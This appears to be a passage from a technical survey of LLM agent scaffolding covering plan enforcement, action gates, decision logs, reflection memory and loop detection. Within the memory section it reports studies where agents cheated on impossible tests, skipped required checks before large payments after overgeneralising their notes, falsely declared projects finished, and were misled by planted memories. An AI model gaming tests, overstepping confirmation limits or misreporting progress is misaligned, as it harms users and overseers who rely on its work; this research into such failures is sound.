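People wrote the plan in SWE-agent, but agents do not reliably follow plans they write themselves either. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested three models that wrote a plan and then acted one step at a time with the plan in their input. A plan counted as kept if the agent carried out its steps in order, with any number of other actions in between. On three of the four benchmarks, agents kept between 12% and 45% of their plans, depending on the model. On the fourth, a set of web-browsing tasks called WebArena, they kept 42% to 68%.

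Agents were less likely to follow longer plans. On ALFWorld, a household game played in text, Gemma-4-26B followed 92% of its shortest plans, half of those with four or five steps, 5% of those with six or seven, and none of the longer ones. These figures count every kind of departure from the plan, so some of the departures were no doubt sensible.

The researchers then replaced the unconstrained agent with programs that carry out the plan's structure. One follows a fixed plan to the end, another revises the remaining plan after each step, a third hands subgoals to separate workers, and a fourth carries out several candidate plans and has a judge pick the most promising result. The success rate rose from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld and from 36% to 44% on SWE-bench Verified.

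Strictness was not the only thing that changed, so this is a weaker argument for enforcement than it first appears. The program that did best on ALFWorld had several candidate plans, so part of the large gain there may come from having more than one try. The models were also poor at choosing which kind of plan a task needed, and a scaffold that enforces whatever the model declares will enforce these bad choices too. For every model and benchmark, always using the single best kind would have beaten the model's own choice.

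### A robot that may take only the planned step

Mahmud, Dhurubo and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Thought and Action*, separated storing a plan from enforcing it. They worked with a mobile robot whose language model calls tools such as "follow me", "describe image" and "set goal", and gave it four versions of the same scaffold:

1. No plan. The model has only its instructions.
2. A temporary plan. The model breaks the task into parts as it goes, but the scaffold does not store the result, and the model may write a different plan later.
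3. A stored plan. The model first writes a sequence of tool calls, which stays in its input until the task is over.
4. An enforced plan. The scaffold stores the sequence and allows only the planned tool at each step.

For a plan *P* = ⟨*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ⟩, the last version obeys the rule

π(*a* | *s*ₜ, *P*) = 0 for every tool *a* other than *a*ₜ, unless replanning is triggered

where *s*ₜ is the situation at step *t*. The rule restricts which tool the model calls but not what it does with the tool. A robot may call "set goal" exactly when the plan says so and still set the wrong goal. The exception for replanning matters a great deal, since without it a blocked corridor would leave the robot stuck, but the paper doesn't spell out what triggers it.

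In the hardest of three simulated tasks, the robot had to follow a user, memorise a spot with a red shelf, handle unrelated requests, and later lead the user back to the shelf. The table gives the number of successes in 20 trials.

| Model | No plan | Temporary plan | Stored plan | Enforced plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 6 | 7 | 7 | 11 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 8 | 8 | 10 | 14 |
| Kimi-K2 | 10 | 13 | 13 | 14 |
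| GPT-4o | 11 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

GPT-OSS-120B's success rate rose from 50% with a stored plan to 70% with an enforced one, while GPT-4o's stayed at 75%. Each model had only 20 trials per condition, so GPT-OSS-120B's four extra successes may well be luck. Mahmud and colleagues call the results indicative and not statistically significant.

The pattern is a little more convincing across all three tasks. The four models together succeeded in 137 of 240 trials without a plan, 163 with a temporary plan, 176 with a stored one and 193 with an enforced one. (The paper misprints some percentages, such as 80% for 17 out of 20, so adding up the counts is safer.) The three open-weight models succeeded in 125 of 180 trials with a stored plan and 143 with an enforced one. GPT-4o did better with a plan than without one, but enforcing the plan did not improve its results further. It succeeded in 51 of 60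 trials with a stored plan and 50 with an enforced one.

The researchers compared the enforced plan with the original scaffold in 40 trials of a navigation task on the physical robot, using GPT-OSS-120B. With the enforced plan, the share of tool calls that repeated an earlier call fell from 19.0% to 6.1%, and the share that were invalid or failed fell from 21.7% to 8.1%. The first result is one of the few direct measurements of an agent repeating itself, but the comparison cannot separate the effect of enforcing the plan from that of writing it down.

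These tasks suit enforcement unusually well because the robot has few tools, the plans are short, and the surroundings, such as the position of a red shelf, don't change while the user talks about something else. In a software project, however, what the agent finds in one file often determines what it should do next, so a fixed sequence of tool calls would be out of date almost immediately.

### Rules in the prompt and rules in code

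A scaffold can also leave the plan free and restrict individual actions instead. In *Aligning Progress and Feasibility*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected actions that ALFWorld had refused to carry out, for instance because the agent had not met the conditions for putting an object somewhere. A model worked out the rule behind each kind of failure and turned it into a short Python function that checks a proposed action before the game receives it. If the function rejects the action, it returns an explanation and a suggested correction, and the agent tries again.

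The researchers compared these functions with rules written in the prompt, using GPT-4o on 50 tasks. In all four versions, the agent also had a staged plan with examples from earlier successes.

| Rules | Tasks solved | Invalid actions | Average number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 21.6% | 20.9 |
| In the prompt | 84% | 12.1% | 18.2 |
| In code | 94% | 11.0% | 16.2 |
| In both | 92% | 4.7% | 16.3 |

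Rules in the prompt prevented almost as many invalid actions as rules in code, but the agent solved 42 tasks with rules in the prompt and 47 with rules in code. Wen and colleagues think that rules in the prompt can make the model too cautious. A model may apply a written rule to cases it was never meant to cover, while a function rejects exactly the actions its conditions describe. With both, the agent made by far the fewest invalid actions but solved 46 tasks, one fewer than with code alone.

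How the researchers selected their functions matters as much as the use of code. They tested each candidate on the recorded actions and discarded any that would have blocked a successful one. Anyone who writes a gate can do the same with a log of earlier runs, though the gate may still block valid actions of a kind the log does not contain.

The gap between putting rules in the prompt and running them as code was larger in *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026), where models had to decide which scenario in a clinical guideline applied to a patient. Adding the guideline's entry rules to the prompt raised exact agreement from 38.3% to 59.5%, and running them as code raised it to 79.9%. Worked examples, longer reasoning and majority votes brought no consistent further gain. The models made a single decision rather than carrying out a long task. But plans with conditions, such as "go back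 to A if the user needs forms", require the same sort of decision, so code should evaluate those conditions where it can.

*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) gives a compact definition of a gate, as a function

*g*(tool, arguments, state of the database) → allow or reject

that calls no model and changes nothing. If a gate rejects a call, the agent receives the reason in place of a result and may plan again. If the gate itself crashes, the call goes through, so a bug in the gate cannot bring the agent to a halt. For a gate that guards something irreversible, one would presumably want the opposite. Of the four gates in the study, a single one, which checks whether a booking is eligible for cancellation, accounted for most of the gain in success. A few precise gates may therefore be enough.

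*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) combines gates of this kind with a plan that remains advisory. Before the agent acts, the model writes its plan in a small programming language, with a condition for each branch. A theorem prover then checks that every tool call meets the tool's requirements, that the plan cannot get stuck, and that no path through it breaks a rule. In one example, a plan for cancelling a flight reservation looks up the booking, checks that it is at most 24 hours old, and cancels it. The prover rejects this plan because it does not check whether the passenger has already flown, and the model has to repair it.

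During the task, the agent sees the remaining steps, and branches disappear as results rule them out. It can still call any tool, and the scaffold blocks a call only if it would break a rule. The displayed plan then shows a permitted way to continue. On 207 tasks with four models, no run broke a rule, which is expected because code blocks every violation. Success was also 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points higher than with the best competing method, depending on the model and benchmark. An optional strict mode for high-stakes work allows only planned steps.

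The drawback is that the rules take work to prepare. A model drafts them from the written policy, and people then have to check the draft against the policy clause by clause and correct it. An airline can spread that work over thousands of similar requests, but it would rarely be worth doing for a one-off programming task.

### Matching strictness to the model, the plan and the task

Suppose that an agent free to depart from its plan succeeds with probability *a*, that an agent held to a sound plan succeeds with probability *e*, and that one held to an unsound plan always fails. If the plan is sound with probability *q*, enforcement pays when

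*qe* > *a*, that is, when *q* > *a*/*e*.

With *e* = 0.9, a weak agent that succeeds half the time on its own should be held to any plan with at least a 56% chance of being sound. The threshold rises to 89% for a strong agent that succeeds 80% of the time on its own.

An unstable task lowers *q* as the work goes on. If each of ten steps has a 5% chance of making the plan obsolete, a plan with a 95% chance of being sound at the start has only a 57% chance at the end (0.95 × 0.95¹⁰). That is barely high enough to justify strict adherence for the weak agent and far too low for the strong one. These numbers are invented, and an agent that can replan will do better than they suggest, because a faulty plan no longer guarantees failure. But they illustrate why the same restriction can help GPT-OSS-120B and do nothing for GPT-4o.

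Restricting the agent to planned actions makes most sense when a weaker model has a well-tested plan and the environment rarely changes, as with the robot or a standard refund. It can also make sense for a strong model when a single wrong action would do serious damage and a person has approved the plan.

A reminder suits a plan that is good but may need changing. This is the case in most long programming tasks, where compaction can remove the plan and new findings can overturn it. The agent can still switch from library A to library B at step 12, as long as the plan is then updated.

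Giving the plan once as advice is enough for a short task, or for a strong model whose habits already match the plan. If nobody knows whether the plan is complete, a strong model may do better with only the goal and the user's requirements, since the performance of Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini dropped less without a plan than with one that left out the reproduction step. A weak model needs the plan more and is less able to make up for missing steps, so developers should improve the plan before enforcing it.

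Nearly all the models in the SWE-agent, robot and ALFWorld rule experiments date from 2025 or earlier. Current models succeed more often without having to follow a plan, which raises *a*, so a plan must be better before enforcing it improves results. The case for gates on fixed rules depends less on the model. Whether a passenger has already flown does not depend on the agent's plan for the cancellation, so a gate can check this and still let the agent change the rest of the plan.

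## Recording decisions and lessons from failure

An agent uses a decision log to record each important decision, the reason for it and the alternatives it rejected. For example, the log might explain why the agent replaced library A with library B. The agent uses a reflection memory to record failures. After an unsuccessful attempt, it writes down what went wrong and what to do instead, then reads the note before trying again.

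In both cases, later steps have to rely on a model's account of the past, so a false entry can keep misleading the agent long after the mistake that produced it.

### What a log entry should contain

Software teams had this problem long before agents did. In Cognitect's *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011), the programmer Michael Nygard pointed out that a newcomer who doesn't know the reason for an old decision can only accept it blindly, which leads to lock-in, or change it blindly, which leads to needless reversals. Nygard proposed a short numbered file for each significant decision, with a title, the context, the decision, its status and its consequences, including the bad ones. A team that reverses a decision keeps the old file and marks it as superseded. The idea of a decision log is older, according to *Architecture Decision Record*, an entry on Martin Fowler's website, but Nygard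 gave this lightweight form its name.

OpenAI's *Using PLANS.md for multi-hour problem solving* (2025) applies the practice to Codex, the company's coding agent. The user adds a file of instructions to the project, and the agent then writes a plan that it must keep up to date. One section is a decision log, which records each decision with its rationale, date and author. Another lists surprises, each with evidence such as test output. The plan must be complete enough for someone with no memory of earlier sessions to resume the work from it. OpenAI reports that a very similar file enabled Codex to work for more than seven hours from one prompt, but does not compare this with a run that lacked the file.

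Neither format has a field for rejected alternatives or for the conditions under which to reopen the decision. An agent needs both, because it will probably come across the same tempting alternative again, and it must then be able to tell a good reason for switching from a poor one. A complete entry for the library example could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Use library B for the PDF export. |
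| Reason | Some customers' names need a Cyrillic font, and the reports must print them correctly. |
| Rejected alternatives | Library A, version 4.2, which cannot embed the font. Two workarounds for A: a substitute font (letters missing) and names as images (nobody can search the text). |
| Evidence | Step 12: the sample report fails in A with a font error. Step 17: the same report prints correctly in B. Command: `make sample-report`. |
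| Revisit if | A newer version of A prints the sample report, or the user needs something that B cannot do. |
| Status | In force since step 18. Replaces decision 1, "use library A". |

When the agent is tempted to go back to A at step 64, the entry shows that clumsy tables are not among the reasons to reopen the question, and it contains a command that will settle in one step whether A still fails. If the user asks for forms that only A can make, the same entry tells the agent to reconsider. (A scaffold can also demand such evidence before it lets the agent overturn a logged decision.)

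OpenAI instructs the agent to log every decision, while Nygard wanted to record only the significant ones. Nygard's policy seems better for an agent. Fifty entries of this size would add perhaps ten thousand tokens to the input at every step if the scaffold showed them all. The scaffold could instead show one line for each decision, and show the full entry when the agent is about to change something that decision concerns.

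Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* describes a simpler record for projects that take many sessions. In the first session, the agent writes a setup script, a progress file and a list of required features, all marked as failing. For a copy of the claude.ai website, the list had over 200 features. In each later session, the agent makes some progress and leaves an update for the next one. Before Anthropic introduced these files, agents had left features half-built and undocumented, so the agent in the next session had to guess what had happened. Agents had also looked at the existing work and declared the project finished. A progress file prevents this confusion, but like a task list, it preserves the reason for a decision only if the model writes it down.

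### What an agent has to rediscover

KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, measured the effort that a missing explanation causes. They had Qwen3.6-27B start work on 75 issues from SWE-bench Verified and interrupted it at up to three points: after its first edit to the program, after its first test result, and after the first edit that followed a failed test. A second agent took over each of the resulting 181 interrupted tasks, starting from the same files. It received either no account of the earlier work, the complete log of the first agent's actions, a free-form summary, or structured notes with fixed fields such as the changed files, the last test result, remaining doubts, possible rollbacks and the recommended next action.

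The table gives the median number of events (actions and tool results) that the second agent needed, and the share of issues solved.

| Account received | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-4-31B | Devstral-Small-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 events, 46.4% | 49 events, 42.5% | 175 events, 34.3% |
| Complete log | 41 events, 52.5% | 21 events, 49.2% | 73 events, 49.2% |
| Summary | 53 events, 51.4% | 33 events, 44.2% | 123 events, 43.6% |
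| Structured notes | 55 events, 50.8% | 39 events, 43.6% | 125 events, 44.8% |

Every account saved a lot of effort, though the figures leave out the work of writing the notes. The gains in solved issues were smaller, and with the two kinds of notes they were statistically significant only for Devstral. The complete log led to the most solved issues with all three models, but it made the second agent's first input about nine times as long as the notes did, and the log of a task lasting many hours would not fit in the context window.

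An agent is more likely to undo earlier work needlessly when it doesn't know why the code looks as it does. In 61 of the 181 interrupted tasks, the first agent had already solved the issue, and the second only had to leave the repair intact. Across the three models, the second agent broke 24 of 183 such repairs when it had no account of the earlier work, compared with 9 when it had the complete log, 7 with the summary and 8 with the structured notes. Most of the improvement came from Devstral, which broke 14 repairs without an account and one with the summary.

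Notes were less useful when the first agent had left the issue unsolved. Gemma completed slightly fewer of these tasks with notes (15.5% with the summary and 16.4% with structured notes) than without them (17.3%), a difference of one or two tasks. Reading individual runs, KC and Budathoki found some second agents that trusted the first agent's mistaken interpretation and continued an unproductive approach, even though the prompt called the notes historical and told the agent to verify important claims.

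The structured notes mixed decisions with test results, file names and advice, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a decision log. The evidence for the log itself is still indirect and comes from this study and Woolford and Suzuki's coding session, where agents kept their direction more often when they could still read what they had said earlier.

### Reflexion

Reflexion, which Noah Shinn and colleagues introduced in 2023, is the best-known form of reflection memory. It has four steps:

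1. The agent attempts the task.
2. It receives feedback, which may be a test result, a signal from the environment or a model's judgement of the attempt.
3. The model reads the attempt and the feedback and writes a short lesson.
4. The scaffold starts the task again from the beginning, with the latest lessons in the agent's input.

The model does not change, so everything the agent learns is in the text. A scaffold can also keep the lesson and restart from an earlier saved state instead of from the beginning. In the 2023 experiments, an agent with Reflexion completed 130 of 134 ALFWorld tasks over a series of retries. It also solved 91% of HumanEval, a set of small programming problems, compared with 80% for GPT-4 alone.

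More recent models still benefit from Reflexion. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) let agents practise for ten rounds and then tested them on tasks they had not seen. Reflexion beat an agent without memory in all nine combinations of three open-weight models and three benchmarks, but the gains varied widely. With Gemma-4-31B, success rose from 72.7% to 98.0% on ALFWorld but only from 44.2% to 44.5% on ScienceWorld, a text game about simple science experiments. Other ways of storing lessons did worse. With ExpeL, which collects general rules from many tasks, the success of the weaker model Llama-4-Scout on ALFWorld fell from 29.3% to 7.2%.

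A model also has to select what is worth writing down. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) compares the notes of two models after 14,000 steps of a Pokémon game. Sonnet 3.5 had 31 files, two of them with nearly the same facts about caterpillars, and was still in the second town. Opus 4.6 had earned three badges and had ten files, including one with lessons from its own failures. One lesson recorded the coordinates between which a wall was solid and the step at which the model had established this.

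### Lessons from tests and lessons from opinion

The feedback in Reflexion's second step can come from a test or from a model's own judgement. A lesson based on a reliable test deserves much more trust, because the test can show that the agent is wrong. An agent that judges its own work is likely to repeat the misunderstanding that caused the failure.

As an invented example, suppose 30% of the lessons an agent might draw from a failure are true. If a test confirms 95% of the true lessons and 5% of the false ones, about 89% of the confirmed lessons are true. If the agent instead judges the lessons itself and approves 90% of the true ones and 60% of the false ones, only 39% of the approved lessons are true. Asking the agent a second time would not help much, since it would tend to repeat its mistakes.

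In Reflexion's 2023 experiments on programming problems, the feedback came from tests that the model had written itself. The rate at which these tests let a wrong program through was 1.4% on the HumanEval benchmark and 16.3% on a similar one, MBPP. On MBPP, Reflexion solved 77% of the problems, while GPT-4 without it solved 80%. So tests an agent writes may be little more reliable than its own judgment of the program.

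Even after a good test, the lesson an agent records is usually broader than the evidence supports. The agent observed at step 12 that the sample report failed in library A, version 4.2, with a font error. "A cannot handle foreign text" is the agent's explanation, which no test has confirmed. According to *MemEvoBench* (2026), a set of safety tests for agents with misleading memories, one way memories lead to bad answers is that agents reuse someone's subjective explanation of a past outcome as a general rule. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) found a related problem in coding agents that reused memories from other kinds of programming tasks. Memories about how to verify work could make an agent overconfident, so that it relied on superficial checks and missed parts of the specification.

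Neither study compares lessons from tests with lessons from opinion under otherwise equal conditions. Storing the observation and the explanation separately is still sensible, because a later step can then use the observation without relying on the explanation.

### Correct lessons in the wrong place

A lesson that is correct for one kind of task can do harm in another. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) gave agents a series of ten maintenance jobs. In each job, a read-only program was correct and its test was out of date, so the right fix was to update the test. The agents often noted a procedure such as "when a test disagrees, update the test". The researchers then gave them tasks from ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the specification and an agent can pass them only by cheating. Opus 4.8 cheated in 29% of these tasks without a memory and in 74% with its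 own notes from the maintenance jobs. The newer Fable 5 was barely affected.

Liang and colleagues describe the problem in terms of scope. Let sc(*H*) be the situations in which the original experience *H* justifies the lesson, and sc(*m*) the situations that the note *m* covers. The agent makes a mistake in writing if the note covers too much:

sc(*m*) \ sc(*H*) ≠ ∅

An agent makes a mistake in reading if it acts on the note in a situation outside sc(*m*). The note "when a test disagrees, update the test" is a mistake in writing, because it omits the condition that the program was known to be correct. If the agent wrote that condition down but later ignored it, that would be a mistake in reading.

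The researchers compared an agent's own notes with the raw transcript of the same conversation, which records the user's exact words and so cannot be broader than what the user said. During small coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file, users had told the agent that it need not keep asking for confirmation. Later the agent faced simulated decisions with much higher stakes, such as a large payment to an unverified account. Without any memory, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted without the necessary check in under 1% of episodes. With the transcript they did so in 10% to 60% of episodes, depending on the model and the kind of task, and with their own notes in 35% to 81%. Most of the notes had turned a remark about one chore into a standing rule. A model judge rated 93% of 599 notes as broader than what the user had said, but these ratings did not consistently predict which notes would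 do harm, so checking a note's wording is not enough.

The harm is greatest when a memory is a ready-made procedure. *STRATA* (2026) reports a group of ScienceWorld tasks in which the memory system Hermes retrieved a procedure for a similar-looking but opposite goal. The agent followed it exactly and scored −100 with one model and −80 with another, while an agent without memory solved the task. *STRATA* links entries with opposite goals, so that retrieving one also retrieves a warning about the other. With links placed by a simple rule, the ScienceWorld score rose from 78.7 to 96.7.

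Another remedy is to leave the part that may change out of the lesson. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) follows three runs of Opus 5 through a puzzle game in which one control reverses its direction from one level to the next. All three runs carried the old direction into the fifth level and failed there at first. Two then rewrote their scripts so that the direction had to be supplied each time, and they found the right one within a few actions at the sixth level. The third replaced the old value with the new one and was wrong again at the sixth level. In the library example, "run the sample report with the current version of A" is a more durable lesson than "A does not work".

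### How false entries survive

An entry may also be false from the start, or become false later. *Memory as an Attack Surface in LLM Agents* (2026) planted false information in agents' memories and then asked them multiple-choice questions. The false memories changed 82 of 1,064 answers, and the effect varied greatly by model. Phi3-14b changed 34% of its cybersecurity answers, while GPT-5.4-Mini changed none in that subject and hardly any in the others.

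An agent can recognise the right answer and still give the wrong one. In an arithmetic example from *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026), the total had always been doubled in earlier problems that contained the word "Tuesday". A new problem mentioned Tuesday but asked only for the total, which was 61. The agent recognised that 61 was correct, but then doubled it and answered 122.

Outdated entries are harder to notice because people rarely say that they have expired. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios in which a later remark makes an earlier memory invalid without contradicting it outright. For instance, a user who mentions that they have moved to another city has probably also left their old gym. Models often accepted questions that assumed the outdated fact, and they had trouble recognizing that one change in a user's life should cast doubt on related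 memories.

Deleting a false lesson may not get rid of it either. Wang and colleagues describe how it can return:

false lesson → actions that follow it → record of those actions → new lesson with the same error

Even after a mistaken lesson is deleted, an agent that draws new lessons from records of its own behaviour can relearn the error from actions the lesson caused. The researchers found associations between earlier and later lessons that fit this account but don't prove it. Their remedy, Anti-Persistence, keeps only records of what happened and the outcomes. For each new task, the agent retrieves similar records and either reads them directly or has a model write new guidance from them, which the scaffold discards afterwards. This design had the highest success rate in seven of the nine combinations of model and benchmark. The records can still carry an error forward, but the agent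 no longer stores a mistaken rule to reuse.

### A second model that decides when to remind

The memories described so far appear either at every step or only when the agent or a search tool retrieves them. In *Remember When It Matters*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a second model to remind the main agent. In their main experiments, this memory agent runs at every step of the main agent's work. It reads the task, the last eight messages and its own notes, which are divided into stable facts and a record of what the main agent has tried and with what result. It first adds, changes or deletes notes, then either writes a short reminder for the main agent's next step or writes nothing. The reminder is supposed to contain only remembered facts and no general advice.

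In one customer-service task, a customer claimed to have Gold status, but the airline's records listed them as an ordinary member. Without reminders, the main agent later paid compensation because of the claim, whereas it relied on the records when it received reminders.

The researchers used Claude Opus 4.6 as the memory agent and tested it with two main agents on 85 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 278 customer-service conversations from τ²-Bench.

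| Benchmark and main agent | Without reminders | With reminders |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench, Sonnet 4.5 | 37.6% | 45.9% |
| Terminal-Bench, Opus 4.6 | 43.5% | 45.9% |
| τ²-Bench, Sonnet 4.5 | 55.0% | 61.8% |
| τ²-Bench, Opus 4.6 | 66.2% | 68.7% |

Sonnet 4.5 gained the most, but its reminders came from a stronger model. When one copy of Opus 4.6 reminded another, the second copy solved only two more Terminal-Bench tasks, which may be due to chance.

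Wu and colleagues' comparisons only weakly support their claim that the choice to stay silent is an important part of the design. On τ²-Bench with Sonnet 4.5, a version that had to write a reminder at every step succeeded in 61.5% of conversations, while the selective version, which could stay silent, succeeded in 61.2%. When the three service domains are weighted equally, the selective version leads by 64.3% to 63.5%. A version that showed the main agent the entire store at every step did worse on both measures (58.6% and 61.5%). So picking out the relevant memory helped, but it is unclear whether the option to stay silent added anything.

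A weak memory agent can make the main agent perform worse. An untrained Qwen3.5-27B lowered its main agent's average score on a set of command-line tasks from 0.709 to 0.693, though after training for this role it raised the score to 0.734. Even Opus sometimes stated a guess too confidently, and such a reminder gives the main agent a false entry when it can do the most harm. The method also requires running a second model throughout the task.

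### Keeping an explicit picture of the present

A log of past events leaves the agent to work out how things stand now. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Memory*, have the agent maintain a written belief state instead, meaning its current estimate of the relevant facts. Their system, called PoS, stores four things:

*B*ₜ = (*W*ₜ, *G*, Δᴱₜ, Δᴬₜ)

*W*ₜ lists the objects involved, their condition and their relations at step *t*. Each condition and relation has a source, a confidence level and, where possible, supporting evidence. *G* is the goal, Δᴱₜ is what the agent still has to find out, and Δᴬₜ is what it still has to accomplish. In the library example, *W*ₜ would contain "the export uses B" and "A 4.2 cannot embed the font (error at step 12)", and Δᴬₜ would contain the long table.

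The agent chooses each action based on this belief state and one open item. After seeing the result, it drafts an update. In a separate step, the same model checks the draft for internal contradictions, such as a microwave listed as both open and closed, and for conflicts with the evidence. The agent then revises the draft before the scaffold stores it. This gives the agent a chance to correct false entries before other decisions depend on them.

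PoS also watches for an agent that keeps acting without getting anywhere. It computes a health score over the most recent steps,

*H* = 1 − max over the two kinds of open item of [*P* · max(*S*, *R*)]

where *P* is the share of open items of one kind that stayed open throughout, *S* the share of steps without progress, and *R* a measure of how often the same situation came back. If two of three open questions have stayed open, eight of ten steps brought no progress and *R* is 0.5, the questions give a score of 1 − ⅔ × 0.8, or about 0.47. When the score falls below a set threshold, the scaffold restricts the next action, for example by requiring it to produce new evidence.

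Luo and colleagues tested PoS on four benchmarks with three models, and it did best in all twelve cases. The gains were largest for the weakest model. On ALFWorld, Qwen3.7-Plus succeeded in 62.7% of tasks when it worked from the full history, 72.4% with the best competing method and 88.8% with PoS. Without the consistency check, its success rate with PoS was only 73.9%, so writing down a belief state helped much less when the agent didn't check it. GLM-5.3 already succeeded in 93.3% of tasks with the full history, and PoS raised this to 97.0%.

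On 103 cases in which the agent had to diagnose software failures, PoS raised the accuracy of Qwen3.7-Plus from 24.3% to 38.8% but used five times as many tokens, most of them to maintain and check the beliefs. Some of the gain may come from using more computation on each task.

### Source, date, scope and expiry

Most scaffolds can't practically check every belief at every step, but they can attach four pieces of information to each entry in a log or memory.

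The source field shows whether an entry comes from a test, a tool result, the user or the model's own reasoning. Code should fill it in where possible. In KC and Budathoki's structured notes, the scaffold entered the changed files and the last test command, and the model wrote only the fields that required judgement. The source field should also point to the run that produced the entry. If a lesson turns out to be false, the scaffold can then find later lessons from runs in which the agent had read it and mark them as doubtful.

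Along with the date, each entry should record the step and the version of whatever it describes. If an entry is marked "Library A, version 4.2", the agent can see that it may not apply to version 5.

The scope describes the situation in which the agent learned the lesson. For the outdated tests, it would be "the program is a correct copy of a published release, and the release notes announce the new behaviour". Agents overgeneralise even from full transcripts, so it is safer for code to check the scope before showing the entry. *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* (2026) points out that memory systems generally give agents retrieved memories without testing whether their assumptions still hold.

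An expiry rule tells the agent when to check again. Suppose a fact has a chance *h* of becoming false in each session, a check takes *c* steps, and acting on a false entry wastes *l* steps. After *n* sessions, a check is worthwhile if

[1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ] · *l* > *c*

With *h* = 0.02, *l* = 30 and *c* = 1, the check is already worth running after two sessions. If it takes ten steps, it can wait until the twenty-first session. These numbers are also invented, but they show why the log entry for library B should contain the command that prints the sample report. With that command, the agent can test the entry in one step and doesn't need to trust it for long.

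Decisions need one exception to this. An expired lesson can go back to being a guess, and an agent that follows the Anti-Persistence design can work out its lessons afresh for every task. But an agent that did the same with its decisions would again have to choose between A and B at each step. When a logged decision is due for a check, the agent should therefore test the evidence behind it and keep library B if the sample report still fails in A.

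## Detecting loops and breaking them

A loop detector is code that searches the scaffold's record of actions and results for repetition without progress, and then warns the agent, blocks its next action or stops the run. Unlike a plan, log or memory, it doesn't depend on the model writing down the right things and then acting on what it wrote. It is easy to write a detector that catches an agent sending the same command five times in a row, but much harder to write one that catches an agent switching from library A to B at step 18 and back to A at step 64.

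### From identical calls to repeated patterns

The simplest detector counts identical actions in a row. It first puts each tool call into a standard form so that differences in spacing don't matter. Fan and colleagues' scaffold counts this way, and any change in a call's arguments resets the count.

An agent that tests its program after every edit sends the same command each time without being stuck in a loop. *DeLoop* (2026) therefore counts a step as a repeat only if an earlier step had both the same call and the same result. In its example, an agent counting clusters of servers on a grid searches for an unvisited server three times without marking the one it found, and gets the same coordinates each time.

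A counter of consecutive repeats misses two alternating actions because each resets the other's count. To catch them, code can check whether the latest actions consist of one short pattern repeated. *CANDID* (Lee and Choi, 2026) looks for patterns of two to four actions and treats clicks on nearly the same spot as the same action. Counting repeats within a window of recent steps may not catch the alternation. In the coding agent Crush, *fix*, by the contributor huaiyuWangh, added a rule that stops the run when the same call with the same result occurs more than five times in ten steps. If two calls strictly alternate, each occurs exactly five times in ten steps, so the rule never stops the run.

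### Comparing the state of the files

An agent can also return its files to an earlier version through edits that look different from the ones before. To detect this, the scaffold has to compare the files themselves, which it can do using a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. Identical files always have the same hash, and different files almost never do.

```
last = hash(files)
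seen = {last: 0}              # hash -> number of the edit

after edit n:
    h = hash(files)
    if h == last:
        report "edit n changed nothing"
    else if h in seen:
        report "edit n restored the state after edit", seen[h]
    seen[h] = n
    last = h
```

Suppose an agent writes the export code for library A, then for B, then restores each version in turn:

| Edit | Export code uses | Hash | Report |
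|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 7c1 | none |
| 2 | B | e04 | none |
| 3 | A | 7c1 | edit 3 restored the state after edit 1 |
| 4 | B | e04 | edit 4 restored the state after edit 2 |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a simpler test, which treats the agent as stuck if its last three outputs or file states are identical. That test would never trigger here, because consecutive states always differ.

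A single return can be harmless. An agent may add a line that prints a variable, read the output and delete the line. The files are then as they were, but the agent has learned something. *TIDE* (2026), a method for diagnosing agent runs, allows for this by separating cycles from loops. A cycle is any path that leads back to an earlier state. It becomes a loop when the agent immediately goes through the same cycle again. The loop ratio is the share of all actions that belong to such repeated cycles:

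LR = Σ (*j* − *i*) / total actions

where each repeated cycle runs from state *i* to state *j*. In the sequence A, B, A, B, A, the first return to A completes a cycle and the second completes a loop, so two of the four moves count and LR is 0.5. This definition tolerates a temporary change, but it fires two edits later than the code above.

Exact hashes also fail to detect a return to an earlier choice if the code is slightly different. When the agent rewrites the export code for A at step 64, the variable names or comments will probably differ from those in the old code. The scaffold could instead hash only the project's list of libraries, which would go from A to B and back to A. But whoever builds the scaffold must then know in advance which parts of a project reflect the agent's decisions.

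### Different actions, same failed idea

The agent's two workarounds for library A, a substitute font and names drawn as images, both assumed that A could be made to print Cyrillic. But they involved different actions, results and files, so none of the detectors above would have fired.

Repeated error messages are a partial clue that an agent is in a loop. *TokenEconomizer* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reduced the output of every failed command to a standardised version of its first error line. In 45 of 60 runs on SWE-Bench tasks, the same error came up more than once. A scaffold that stopped every run at its first repeated error would have ended nine runs that failed and 36 that went on to succeed.

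Their scaffold therefore looks more closely at a run when errors repeat, when many occur in a short time, or when the run is much longer than earlier successful ones in the same project. A model then reads a digest of the recent commands, edited files and errors, and judges whether the agent is stuck or still making progress on a hard problem. If the model is confident that the agent is stuck, the scaffold prompts the agent to try something else. If the model reaches the same verdict again later, the scaffold ends the run.

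Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, also supplements a simple check for identical calls with a model's judgement. At first, the model wrongly flagged ordinary batch work, such as adding a header to many files, as a loop. *fix(core): reduce LLM-based loop detection false positives* (SandyTao520, 2026) gives several causes. The model received only the recent steps and not the user's request, which might have called for fifty similar edits. Its prompt also described repetition vaguely and lacked an instruction to compare the calls' arguments.

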